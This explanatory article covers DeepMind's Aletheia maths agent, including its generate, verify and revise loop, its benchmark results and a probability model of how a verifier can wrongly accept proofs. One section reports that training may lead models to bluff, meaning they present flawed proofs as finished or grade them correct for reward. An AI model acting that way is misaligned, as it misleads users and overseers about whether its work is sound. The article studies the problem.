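# Aletheia's generate, verify and revise loop on Gemini Deep Think

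## What Aletheia is and what it was built from

Aletheia is a mathematics research agent that Google DeepMind announced in February 2026. A user gives it a problem in ordinary mathematical English. Its Generator writes a proof, and its Verifier checks the proof in a separate step. If the proof fails the check, Aletheia either repairs it with its Reviser or discards it and starts again. The user receives a written solution or a notice that Aletheia found none. All three parts call a Gemini model, and DeepMind built the agent on Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Google's models that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering.

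*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia's design and results. The results include a research paper on eigenweights (certain constants in arithmetic geometry) whose mathematics Aletheia worked out without human intervention, and answers to a few of the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. Feng and colleagues call successes on research problems rare and rate none of their own results as a major advance. The design is of more lasting interest than these results. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reported that Aletheia reasoned better than Deep Think alone while using less computation. If that is right, some errors remain even when a model has longer to think.

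The main paper has 28 authors. Tony Feng, a mathematician at both DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, is listed first, followed by the engineer Trieu Trinh. Quoc Le and Thang Luong are listed last and were the principal investigators on the project's Erdős work. Luong had already led the technical side of DeepMind's entry in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Trinh had worked on it, and Feng had supplied data and evaluations for it.

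*Aletheia* is the ancient Greek word for truth. The name began as an internal codename, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that it is a homage to the Greek goddess of truth, chosen because the system has a verifier. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) give a second explanation in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, based on the needs of the system's users. Few experts can judge a research-level proof, their time is short, and a wrong proof that looks right takes up hours of it. The team suspected that many of these experts would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more reliable.

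### Proofs in prose and proofs in code

A mathematical proof starts from agreed assumptions or results already proved, and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from what came before. For example, to prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even one, we can write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, or 2(a + b + 1), which is even because it is twice a whole number. Trying examples could never prove the claim, because there are infinitely many pairs of odd numbers.

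The argument just given is a natural-language proof, written in ordinary prose with some symbols. It leaves the reader to fill in small details, such as the fact that a + b + 1 is a whole number. Proofs in research papers leave much larger gaps. An author may write that a step follows "by a standard argument", or use a theorem from someone else's fifty-page paper, and a specialist has to decide whether the gap can be filled and whether the theorem covers the case.

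A formal proof leaves no such gaps. Its author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a computer program checks every step against fixed rules. But mathematicians have translated only a tiny part of the research literature into Lean, which Feng and colleagues give in the Erdős report as one reason for working in English. Aletheia's output is therefore a candidate solution, a proof that human experts still have to confirm. Its Verifier is a language model that reads prose, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes as a human referee, as well as some others.

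### Model, compute and harness

A large language model learns from a huge body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In discussions of Aletheia, "base model" means the trained Gemini model that both Deep Think and Aletheia call. Elsewhere in the field, the term often means a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

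Inference-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning, making many attempts in parallel, or reviewing a finished answer. Aletheia's loop is one way of using more inference-time compute, and the amount varies with the problem. The dispute over whether more computing time would have been enough is therefore about whether to use that time for more thinking of the same kind or for separate steps with different jobs.

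Those separate steps come from the harness, the program and prompts around a model. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research, defines harnesses as code that calls models. The harness controls what the model is asked, in what order, and what happens to its answers, but it does not change the model's parameters. A harness can turn a model into an agent. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) defines an agent as a system with a language model at its core and mechanisms such as planning, memory and tool use around it, and gives Aletheia as its example. Aletheia's tools include Google Search and web browsing, which it uses to look up published results.

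### Gemini Deep Think, as far as Google has described it

Deep Think generates many ideas at once, considers them together, and can revise or combine them before answering, according to *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, Google's August 2025 post announcing the mode's release to paying subscribers. An ordinary reasoning model instead works through a problem in one long chain of text. Deep Think also gets more time per question, and Google trained it with reinforcement learning to use that time. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever scored well.

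Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the model as a sparse mixture of experts, a network that activates only some of its parameters for each token. It accepts up to a million tokens of input and can write up to 192,000, well over a hundred thousand words. Its reinforcement learning used data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving. Google also gave the model "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems", but this wording leaves it unclear whether the model learned from the solutions in training or could consult them while answering.

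In its model card and posts, Google doesn't say how many lines of reasoning Deep Think runs in parallel, or how it chooses among them or merges them. Google calls the reinforcement-learning techniques novel but doesn't describe them. It also doesn't explain how the training scored proofs written in prose, where no program can simply check the answer. Even less is documented about the later versions. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries up to November 2026, has a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but none for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

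If Deep Think revises and combines ideas before it answers, it may well do some checking of its own, though nobody outside Google can tell how much. Comparing Aletheia with Deep Think would then measure what a separate, explicit check adds to a system that already does some checking internally.

It is also hard to estimate how much time or money a run of Aletheia takes. Feng and colleagues give the computation it used on each FirstProof problem as a multiple of what it used on an earlier Erdős problem, number 1051. Mathematicians can use these multiples to compare problems, but not to work out how long a run would take or what it would cost.

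### The Olympiad result

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which teams of six pre-university students attempt six problems, each worth seven points. On 21 July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that an advanced version of Deep Think had solved five of that year's six problems perfectly. It scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, which about 8% of contestants win. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI's model got the same score, and Willison (2025) noted in a blog post that both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6.

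DeepMind's method changed as much as its score between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 its specialist systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems for 28 points, a silver-medal standard. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025 Deep Think worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. A Gemini model could now write prose proofs that satisfied expert graders, an ability that Aletheia's design depends on.

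The Olympiad confirmed that the answers were correct and complete, but it did not examine the system or how DeepMind ran it. DeepMind had included general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems in the model's instructions. Subscribers received a faster variant of the gold-medal version. This variant scored 60.7% on the same six problems according to Google DeepMind's card, a bronze-medal grade, while the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. Google has said that the gold-medal version took hours over complex problems. Thinking time probably explains part of the gap between gold and bronze, but Google has not said what else differed.

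Unlike Olympiad problems, research problems may have no known solution, and they usually require knowledge of many more theorems. Luong and Mirrokni write that models often have a superficial understanding of advanced subjects, where training data is scarce, and make things up. They present Aletheia as the remedy.

### Dates and versions

Aletheia's published record covers about three months, from a first large run in December 2025 to a revised paper in March 2026. It deals mainly with two sets of problems. For the first, the team took the 700 problems then marked open in the online database of Erdős's conjectures that the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched in 2023. The second is FirstProof, ten questions from the unpublished work of professional mathematicians, who released them on 5 February 2026 and withheld their solutions until the end of 13 February.

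Google upgraded Deep Think in the middle of that window. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced the new version on 12 February, and 9to5Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets 'major upgrade' aimed at practical applications* (2026) reported it the same day. One of the two FirstProof runs used the new version's base model.

| Date | Event | Gemini version |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | DeepMind announces the Olympiad result | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, gold-medal version |
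| 2–9 December 2025 | Aletheia runs on 700 open Erdős problems | November 2025 base model of Gemini 3 |
| 29 January 2026 | Report on the Erdős run | Same as the December run |
| 10 February 2026 | First version of the main paper | January 2026 base model for Aletheia's benchmark tests |
| 11 February 2026 | DeepMind's blog post on Aletheia | Same benchmark tests |
| 12 February 2026 | Google upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 base model |
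| 24 February 2026 | Report on FirstProof | January and February 2026 base models, one run each |
| 6 March 2026 | Revised main paper, with a summary of FirstProof | No new runs |

The January report counted five apparently new solutions to Erdős problems. By February the count was four, because problem 935 had moved to the list of those already solved in the literature.

DeepMind has since turned to other systems. In early December 2026, DeepMind and Carlo Pagano, one of Aletheia's authors, posted a proof of a case of a 1984 conjecture by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the arguments came from Cogentic, an internal multi-agent system.

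The right-hand column of the table gives a reason not to read Aletheia's scores as steady improvement. Feng and colleagues write in the main paper that the November base model turned out to be substantially weaker than the January one. The harness, the program around the model, also changed. In the FirstProof report they credit improvements in both the base models and the harness, which they call scaffolding. Aletheia's answers were right far more often in February than in December, but by then it had a better model, a better harness and a different set of problems, and the published figures do not separate the effects of these three changes.

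Aletheia attempted the ten FirstProof problems twice, once with the January base model and once with the February one. Experts' verdicts on the two runs differed for three problems, and the newer model was not ahead on all three. With only one run of each model, the difference could come from the models or from chance. Measuring what the loop contributes requires running the same base model without it. Feng and colleagues did this on a small scale by giving Deep Think alone the prompts on which Aletheia had succeeded.

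## How the loop works, step by step

Aletheia's Verifier gives each candidate solution from the Generator one of three verdicts. In the flowchart that Luong and Mirrokni published, a correct candidate becomes the final output. A candidate that needs minor fixes goes to the Reviser, and the Verifier then checks the revised version. If the candidate is critically flawed, the Generator starts again from the problem.

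For the earlier claim that two odd numbers always add up to an even one, the Generator's first candidate might list a hundred pairs of odd numbers and note that every sum is even. Examples cannot prove the claim, and no small change would fix the argument, so the Verifier should call it critically flawed. On the next try, the Generator might write both numbers as 2a + 1, which gives a sum of 4a + 2, or 2(2a + 1). The idea works, but using the same letter twice limits the proof to pairs of equal numbers, so the Verifier should ask for a minor fix. The Reviser then changes the second number to 2b + 1 and recalculates the sum, the Verifier approves the new version, and the user receives it. Candidates for research problems are much longer and their flaws are far harder to spot, but they follow the same paths through the loop.

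The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
candidate = Generator(problem)
repeat up to the attempt limit:
    verdict, critique = Verifier(problem, candidate)
    if verdict is "correct":
        return candidate
    if verdict is "minor fixes needed":
        candidate = Reviser(problem, candidate, critique)
    if verdict is "critically flawed":
        candidate = Generator(problem)
return "No solution found"
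```

DeepMind has not released Aletheia's code, so the lines above are a reconstruction from the flowchart and the main paper. Feng and colleagues write that the three parts, which they call subagents, interact until the Verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. They leave some details open. In the reconstruction, each revision counts as an attempt, but the real program may count only fresh starts. The Generator also starts again there without the Verifier's critique. If the real Generator does receive the critique, it can avoid a dead end already tried, but it may stay too close to a failed approach.

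A run can also end because time runs out. In the FirstProof report, Feng and colleagues write that when Aletheia had no solution, it either printed "No solution found" or returned nothing within the time limit. "No solution found" means that every candidate failed the check, whereas a run that timed out may still have been repairing a good one.

### Inside each subagent

Each box in the flowchart stands for several calls to the model. According to the main paper, every subagent organises its own calls to a Gemini base model. Within a single attempt, the Generator might develop several approaches and keep one, and the Verifier might check a proof several times before giving a verdict, but DeepMind hasn't said whether they do. It is also unclear whether the Generator is Deep Think itself or something the team built separately on the same base model.

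The amount of computation varies widely between problems. The seventh FirstProof problem had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book by the mathematician Shmuel Weinberger, and Aletheia used roughly ten times more computation on it than the team had seen on any previous problem. Feng and colleagues explain that the Generator needed much more computation to produce a candidate, and the candidate then needed more rounds with the Verifier before it passed.

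The team also tried a variant that forced the Generator to use more computation than the harness would have allotted. They stopped it to save computation soon after it solved problems 2 and 9. Ordinary Aletheia also solved both, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra computation helps with problems the normal loop can't solve.

DeepMind has published the problem statements that it gave Aletheia and many of the solutions that came back. It has not published:

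- the internal prompts of the Generator, the Verifier and the Reviser
- the limit on attempts, or the time limit in the FirstProof runs
- the number of model calls inside each subagent, and the computation that each call uses
- what one subagent passes to the next besides the candidate itself

If another team built a system with the same flowchart and it did worse than Aletheia, nobody could tell whether the prompts, the limits or the model caused the difference.

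### The one checking prompt that DeepMind published

For FirstProof, the team added another check after Aletheia's own. They ran each solution that Aletheia returned through Gemini 3 Deep Think with a fixed prompt, which differs from the internal Verifier's prompt and which Feng and colleagues print in full. This check runs outside the loop, so a proof that fails it is discarded without prompting another attempt from the Generator.

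The prompt casts the model as an "expert peer reviewer for a top-tier academic journal". Before judging the candidate, the model has to analyse the problem independently, working out what method a correct solution would use and which unusual cases might cause trouble. It then checks the candidate line by line for logical fallacies, unstated assumptions, calculation errors and lack of rigor. Citations need exact statement numbers and must lead to peer-reviewed articles or preprints, because the organisers of FirstProof had asked for that. After this the model writes a short critique, gives exactly one verdict, and acts on it:

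| Verdict | When it applies | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| CORRECT | The proof is flawless, fully rigorous and needs no changes | A brief reason why it meets publication standards |
| FIXABLE | The core approach is sound, but the proof has minor errors, skips necessary steps or lacks rigor | A complete corrected proof |
| WRONG | The proof relies on invalid logic, or only a new core approach could save it | An explanation of the fatal flaw, with no new solution |

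The independent analysis and the order of the output are both sensible precautions. A model that has already worked out where the difficulty lies can compare the candidate with its own analysis. Because a model writes its text in sequence, it can also take a list of faults into account when the verdict comes after the list. The order may matter less with Deep Think, which does most of its reasoning before it writes any of the answer.

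Aletheia's two runs returned thirteen solutions in total. The extra check marked ten as CORRECT. It marked the February model's proofs of problems 5 and 7 as FIXABLE and rewrote them. It rejected the January model's proof of problem 3 as WRONG, and the team reported that problem as unanswered. If Aletheia returns only what its own Verifier has approved, then two checks by closely related models gave different results for that proof.

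The three verdicts correspond closely to the three routes in Aletheia's flowchart, and the internal prompt may well resemble this one. In Aletheia's loop, a repaired proof goes back to the Verifier, but here the model finds the faults and writes the corrected version in the same response. The pipeline that Feng and colleagues describe has no further automatic check on that version. The rewritten proof of problem 7 was produced this way, and experts later judged it critically flawed, though another check by the same model might have missed the flaw too.

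### More attempts give more answers

A checker that reads many proofs will eventually pass a wrong one. A simple probability model illustrates how much this matters. The model is not DeepMind's, and its numbers are invented. It leaves out the Reviser, so every attempt is a fresh proof, and it assumes the attempts are independent.

Let p be the probability that a fresh proof is right. Let a be the probability that the Verifier passes a right proof, and b the probability that it passes a wrong one, which is a false acceptance. An attempt ends in a right proof that passes with probability pa, and in a wrong proof that passes with probability (1 − p)b. The share of accepted proofs that are right is therefore

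pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose the Verifier passes 90% of right proofs and only 5% of wrong ones. On a problem where one fresh proof in ten is right, a thousand attempts would contain 100 right proofs, of which 90 pass, and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. So 90 of the 135 accepted proofs are right, or 67%. On a harder problem, where one fresh proof in a hundred is right, a thousand attempts would yield only 9 accepted proofs that are right and about 50 that are wrong. Only 15% of the accepted proofs are then right, even though the Verifier's error rates haven't changed.

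| Chance that a fresh proof is right | Chance of an answer in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 77% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 1% | 6% | 45% | 95% | 15% |

The last column doesn't depend on the number of attempts, because the loop stops at the first proof that passes and each attempt is a fresh draw with the same odds. More attempts make the user more likely to get an answer, but they don't make that answer more reliable.

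For a mixed set of problems, more attempts can lower accuracy. Suppose half the problems are of the easier kind in the table and half are of the harder kind. With one attempt at each problem, 51% of the answers are right. This falls to 48% with ten attempts and 41% with no limit, because a growing share of the answers are to hard problems, and most of those are wrong. A low limit on attempts may save money, and it also acts as a crude filter against doubtful answers.

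To see what would make the answers more reliable, it helps to write the same formula in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted proof is right are

p/(1 − p) × a/b.

Passing the check multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by a/b, which is 18 in this example. A better Verifier raises that ratio, and here reducing false acceptances helps much more than reducing false rejections. If the Verifier passed every correct proof, the 67% and 15% would rise only to 69% and 17%. If it instead cut false acceptances from 5% to 1%, they would rise to 91% and 48%. Raising p also improves the odds, but that takes a better Generator or a better base model.

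Aletheia differs from the model in two ways, which may have opposite effects. First, its attempts are probably not independent, since the same base model writes them all and can take the same wrong approach every time. Extra attempts would then produce fewer new answers than the table suggests. Second, Aletheia revises proofs, which could help or hurt. Revising a nearly correct proof using a description of its flaws should work better than starting again. But the Reviser can only respond to flaws that the Verifier has found. If the Verifier finds one flaw in a wrong proof and misses another, fixing the first makes a false acceptance more likely. DeepMind hasn't published values of p, a or b for Aletheia, so we can't say which effect is larger.

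In the model, a long search is a reason to doubt the result, because it suggests that the problem is hard. The FirstProof team reasoned similarly about the January model's proof of problem 7, which arrived late and was in a subject they had little expertise in. Feng and colleagues guessed that the proof was wrong, based on their experience with solutions of such complexity, but all three experts who later assessed it judged it correct.

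### Voting and picking the best

Majority voting is probably the simplest way to use many attempts. A program asks the model the same question many times and returns the most common final answer. This works well when the answer is a number, but two proofs of the same theorem rarely match line by line, so the program can't count matching proofs. If the problem has a final answer, the program can compare those answers alone, but twenty attempts can all reach the right number through unsound derivations.

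Picking the best of many samples works for proofs. MathArena, a project that tests language models on recent mathematics competitions, used this method on the 2025 Olympiad. Each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose the most promising one for human graders. GPT-5 scored 38.1% and Grok-4 21.4%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in between (Huang and Yang, 2025, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*).

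Best-of-32 sampling compares the candidates with each other, so it always picks one, even when all of them are bad. If each proof has a 1% chance of being right, all 32 will be wrong about 72% of the time, and even a perfect judge would then have to choose a wrong proof. Aletheia's Verifier compares each candidate with a fixed standard and can reject them all. A best-of-32 program with a minimum score could do the same, which would make it close to Aletheia without the revision step.

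### Huang and Yang's pipeline

Huang and Yang used MathArena's scores as the baseline for a design that is much closer to Aletheia's and older than it. Their program works with any capable language model and has six steps:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigor ahead of reaching the final answer, and tell it to present partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews and improves its own draft.
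3. Under a separate prompt, the model checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report.
4. Optionally, the model goes through the bug report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model corrects the solution using the report, and the new version returns to the check.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious errors.

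Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens in one call, and Huang and Yang found that the first draft almost always used up this budget. The self-review in the second step gives the model another budget to continue with. Part of the benefit of such a pipeline therefore comes from the extra thinking tokens, and a model with a larger budget per call would need it less.

Unlike the prompt that DeepMind published, the checking prompt forbids repairs, so the model must only verify the proof and leave the fixing to a later call. The prompt also separates two types of fault. A critical error, such as a false calculation or a logical fallacy, breaks the chain of reasoning. The model skips everything that depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. A justification gap is an incomplete argument for a conclusion that may be true.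 The model notes the gap, assumes the conclusion and continues checking. The bug report can therefore list faults from the whole proof rather than only the first one.

Huang and Yang did not measure how often their verifier errs. Their impression from long use is that it seldom misses a critical error but sometimes flags gaps that no mathematician would mind. They therefore added the review of the bug report to catch unfair criticism of good proofs, and the five passes to keep bad proofs from reaching the user.

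In the probability model, if the five checks erred independently, a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong proofs on one check would accept about three in ten million after five. It would also accept only 59% of correct proofs, but nearly everything it accepted would be correct, even on the harder problem. If, however, one wrong proof in a hundred contained a flaw that the verifier missed every time, only 37% of the accepted proofs on the harder problem would be correct. More checks would not raise that share, because repetition removes only the errors that come from chance.

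With each of the three models, the pipeline solved five of the six Olympiad problems, failing only on problem 6. (Huang and Yang put this at about 85.7%, but five full scores out of six come to 83.3%.) Its first solutions to problems 1 and 2 used hints to try induction and analytic geometry, respectively, but it later solved both without hints at a higher cost. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, where the pipeline scored 94.5% and the model alone 57.7%. This is better evidence because outsiders ran the test, on problems that appeared after the code did.

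Neither comparison holds computation equal, so the gains come from the pipeline together with its extra computation. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" on each Olympiad problem and don't give the total. The pipeline's five final checks alone take more calls than a single answer.

Apart from its tools, such as web search, Aletheia differs from this pipeline mainly in how it handles failed solutions. Huang and Yang's program tries to repair every failed solution, however serious the flaw, and starts over only when someone reruns the whole procedure. Aletheia sends a critically flawed candidate straight back to the Generator. That should save work when an approach is hopeless, but it also makes the Verifier's errors matter more, because a good proof wrongly marked as critically flawed is lost.

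Systems built after Aletheia use both kinds of routing. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, describe Rethlas, an agent with a generator and a verifier but no separate reviser. When a proof fails, the generator revises it using the verifier's feedback. It also keeps a working memory of the examples, counterexamples and plans it has tried, which later attempts can use. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) applies a similar loop to simple computing machines and has an evaluator score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. A score of 0.5 is for proofs that are generally correct but have minor errors or omissions, much like Aletheia's "minor fixes needed".

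### Two other designs from Google

In the main paper, Feng and colleagues write that others have demonstrated similar loops, and they cite Huang and Yang's pipeline and a system called FullProof. They say they learned of FullProof only after collecting their own results.

George Salafatinos developed FullProof on top of Gemini while working at DeepMind. It is unpublished, and almost nothing is known about how it works inside. The main clue is that Feng and colleagues group it with agents that verify and refine their own work. In its best-known use, FullProof and Deep Think helped prove a theorem in algebraic geometry, presented in *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps* (Bryan, Elek and colleagues, 2026). The theorem implies a formula that counts certain maps from a line into a space of nested subspaces.

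The mathematicians' original questions led up to that formula through easier cases. The AI systems proved several of the special cases, but none could generalise them to prove even the formula. Bryan and colleagues then studied the machine-written proofs, found an intermediate statement that they could see how to extend, and wrote new prompts that hinted at the strategy. With the hint, the systems proved the formula and then the stronger theorem. In the probability model, the mathematicians raised p by asking a better question, which a verifier can't do because it only sorts the proofs it receives. The case is therefore better evidence about collaboration than about what FullProof's loop could do without human help, the way DeepMind used Aletheia on FirstProof.

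Google's companion paper, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026), describes a different approach to checking. For most of the work, researchers in computer science, economics and physics used an internal version of Deep Think with "a long linear chain of interactive verification calls at the output". Human experts then checked the results. A linear chain passes a solution from one check to the next, and the paper doesn't mention any verdict that would make the model start again from scratch. It also doesn't give the number of calls in the chain or explain what happens when one of them finds a fatal error.

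In most of these projects the researcher worked with the model in conversation, so they could point out such an error and the model would try again. Woodruff and colleagues say that ordinary prompts for reviewing complex proofs often give superficial results. They also describe a checking routine that resembles the review of the bug report in Huang and Yang's pipeline. The model reviews a paper, criticises its own review for invented problems, and then refines the review. In one case this exposed a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that claimed a major result. The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, but its construction achieved only statistical consistency, which is weaker.

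## Why a separate check finds errors the model missed

DeepMind noticed that its models overlook some flaws while writing an answer, but can recognise them afterwards if they are given a suitable prompt and see the final answer without the reasoning that led to it. Feng and colleagues say this observation motivated Aletheia's design, though they give no figures for how often it happens.

Feng and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, training may encourage the model to guess or bluff. If a model is rewarded when its answer scores well and gets nothing for admitting failure, it earns the most reward by always submitting an answer that looks finished. Second, the model's own reasoning trace may mislead it. A language model predicts what comes next from the text so far, so several thousand words in favour of a conclusion can make the model more likely to produce that conclusion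 even when the argument is wrong. The researchers write that separating the check works in practice whatever the reason, and they report no experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

Such an experiment is easy to describe, because the explanations make different predictions. If the model bluffs, it is able to see the flaw, and asking it to check instead of write should bring this out even with the whole trace in view. If the trace misleads, the new task should do little until someone removes the trace. The same trace should also fool other models, which had no part in writing it. A team could take one set of proofs, some right and some wrong, and run four conditions:

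| | Trace visible | Trace hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides whether to submit the proof as its own answer | Ordinary use of a reasoning model | Better detection here points to a misleading trace |
| Model checks the proof as a referee | Better detection here points to bluffing | The arrangement behind Aletheia |

DeepMind's observation compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, so two things change at once. The experiment would need correct proofs as well as incorrect ones, since a prompt that only makes the model harsher also catches more errors. It would also need equal thinking time in every cell, because checking a proof again uses extra computation.

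### Partial tests of the two explanations

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) makes a comparison close to the one between the two cells of the bottom row. Ten models judged short answers as right or wrong, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning that had led to it. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to 500 grade-school mathematics problems, 30 of which it had got wrong. It passed 12 of the 30 wrong answers when it saw only the answers, and 26 when it also saw the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning also cut the number of right answers it rejected from 112 to 1, so its overall accuracy rose from 75% to 95% even though it caught far fewer errors. A pass from the check that included the reasoning was therefore very weak evidence that an answer was right.

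Stronger judges did better. On 500 factual questions, showing Claude Sonnet 4.5 the reasoning cut the number of wrong answers it passed from 110 to 29 of 384, but raised the number of right answers it rejected from 11 to 51 of 116. Every judge, however, passed more wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B. A reasoning trace can therefore mislead a checker, as DeepMind suspected. The test applies only partly to Aletheia, because judges who weren't shown the reasoning saw just an answer, whereas a proof is itself a long argument for its conclusion and may mislead in the same way.

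In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found evidence for a cause in training by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of this gap, even though the wrong text was still in the context, so a misleading context can't be the main cause there. Tsui attributes the gap to fine-tuning data that contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake, which suggests that the models lack the habit of correcting themselves, more than that they are bluffing.

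Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe behavior much closer to bluffing. When they asked their model to write a proof and grade it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then changed the reward so that the quality of the proof counted for 76% and an accurate, well-supported self-assessment for 24%, which gave the model a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it. After this training, the proofs that the model itself rated best out of 32 attempts scored well above its average, even though it wrote each self-assessment directly after the proof, with nothing hidden from it. These results are probably the best evidence for the bluffing explanation, though the scores came from the team's own verifier.

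*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the most direct test of a fresh start, found a small difference. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the pieces reviewed them either in the same session or in a new one that showed only the finished text. On a score that combines finding real errors with avoiding false alarms, the new session got 28.6% and the old one 27.1%, a difference well within chance. Song also had to exclude one run of doubtful origin, and the new session hid the original request as well as the conversation. None of these tests used research proofs or Gemini Deep Think. Both of DeepMind's explanations may be partly right, and how much each matters may depend on how a model was trained.

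### What has changed since 2023

A few years ago, asking a model to check itself usually made its answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The weaker GPT-3.5 turned right answers into wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop at the first right answer, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. So GPT-4 could fix some of its mistakes, but it couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

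Models now get far more practice at correcting themselves in training. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in fine-tuning data. The median example in ordinary datasets had none, while the medians in two large datasets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, against 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Even models without special training for long reasoning may have had more of this ability than the early studies suggested. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the middle of models' reasoning and saw a range of open models recover from them.

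Aletheia's design also avoids part of the 2023 problem. Its Verifier judges a proof before anything changes, so an approved proof goes to the user untouched. Repairing errors is still a separate difficulty. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that better error detection did not significantly raise one model's accuracy, because most of its failed attempts had no correct beginning worth keeping and a retry was little more than a fresh guess. Detection still helps a system that can decline to answer, because it can withhold answers it finds to be wrong.

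### Three premises and one lazy proof step

The case for letting a model check its own proofs depends on three premises:

1. Checking a proof is easier than finding one.
2. A model can therefore check proofs that it could not reliably write.
3. Its mistakes in checking are sufficiently independent of its mistakes in writing.

A proof might contain the line "The function f is continuous between 0 and 1, endpoints excluded, so standard theorems imply that it reaches a maximum there." This is false because the theorem the writer has in mind requires the endpoints. Without them, the function f(x) = x gets closer to 1 but never reaches a largest value.

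Checking is easier than finding for a puzzle like Sudoku, where anyone can confirm a filled grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on logical and mathematical tasks and least on tasks that depend on factual knowledge, where the checker needs to know the same things as the solver. A checker has to treat the line about standard theorems as a question of fact, although the line looks like logic. It must work out which theorem the writer means and recall that theorem's conditions, and the proof doesn't help with either. The checker could simply object that the step lacks a justification, but that objection applies equally to the correct version of the line, with endpoints included, and to a great deal of published mathematics.

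A model that missed the condition while writing might catch it while checking, because writing requires working out a whole strategy, while checking can focus computation on one line. The chance improves as the question gets narrower. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a single open model, gpt-oss-120b, on solutions to research problems from FirstProof. On a standard score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of good from bad, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged whether one named error was real and serious. "Does this theorem need the endpoints?" is much easier to answer than "Is this proof right?", although something still has to come up with the narrower question.

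Independence is the assumption least likely to hold for a lazy step. A model that strongly associates "continuous" with "reaches a maximum" still does so when it checks. Model judges also tend to make mistakes on this style of writing. In *C2-Faith* (2026), the steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted were unusually rich in procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", while the errors it caught more often involved concrete expressions such as fractions and roots. A phrase like "standard theorems imply" contains nothing to recalculate. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in people. Its 800 participants each read one piece of machine reasoning about a moral scenario. An error was flagged by 69% of those shown a contradiction, but by only 39% of those shown reasoning with a missing step. Models given the same task also missed omissions most. Moral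 scenarios are far from mathematics, but a missing step is hard to see in either because nothing on the page looks wrong.

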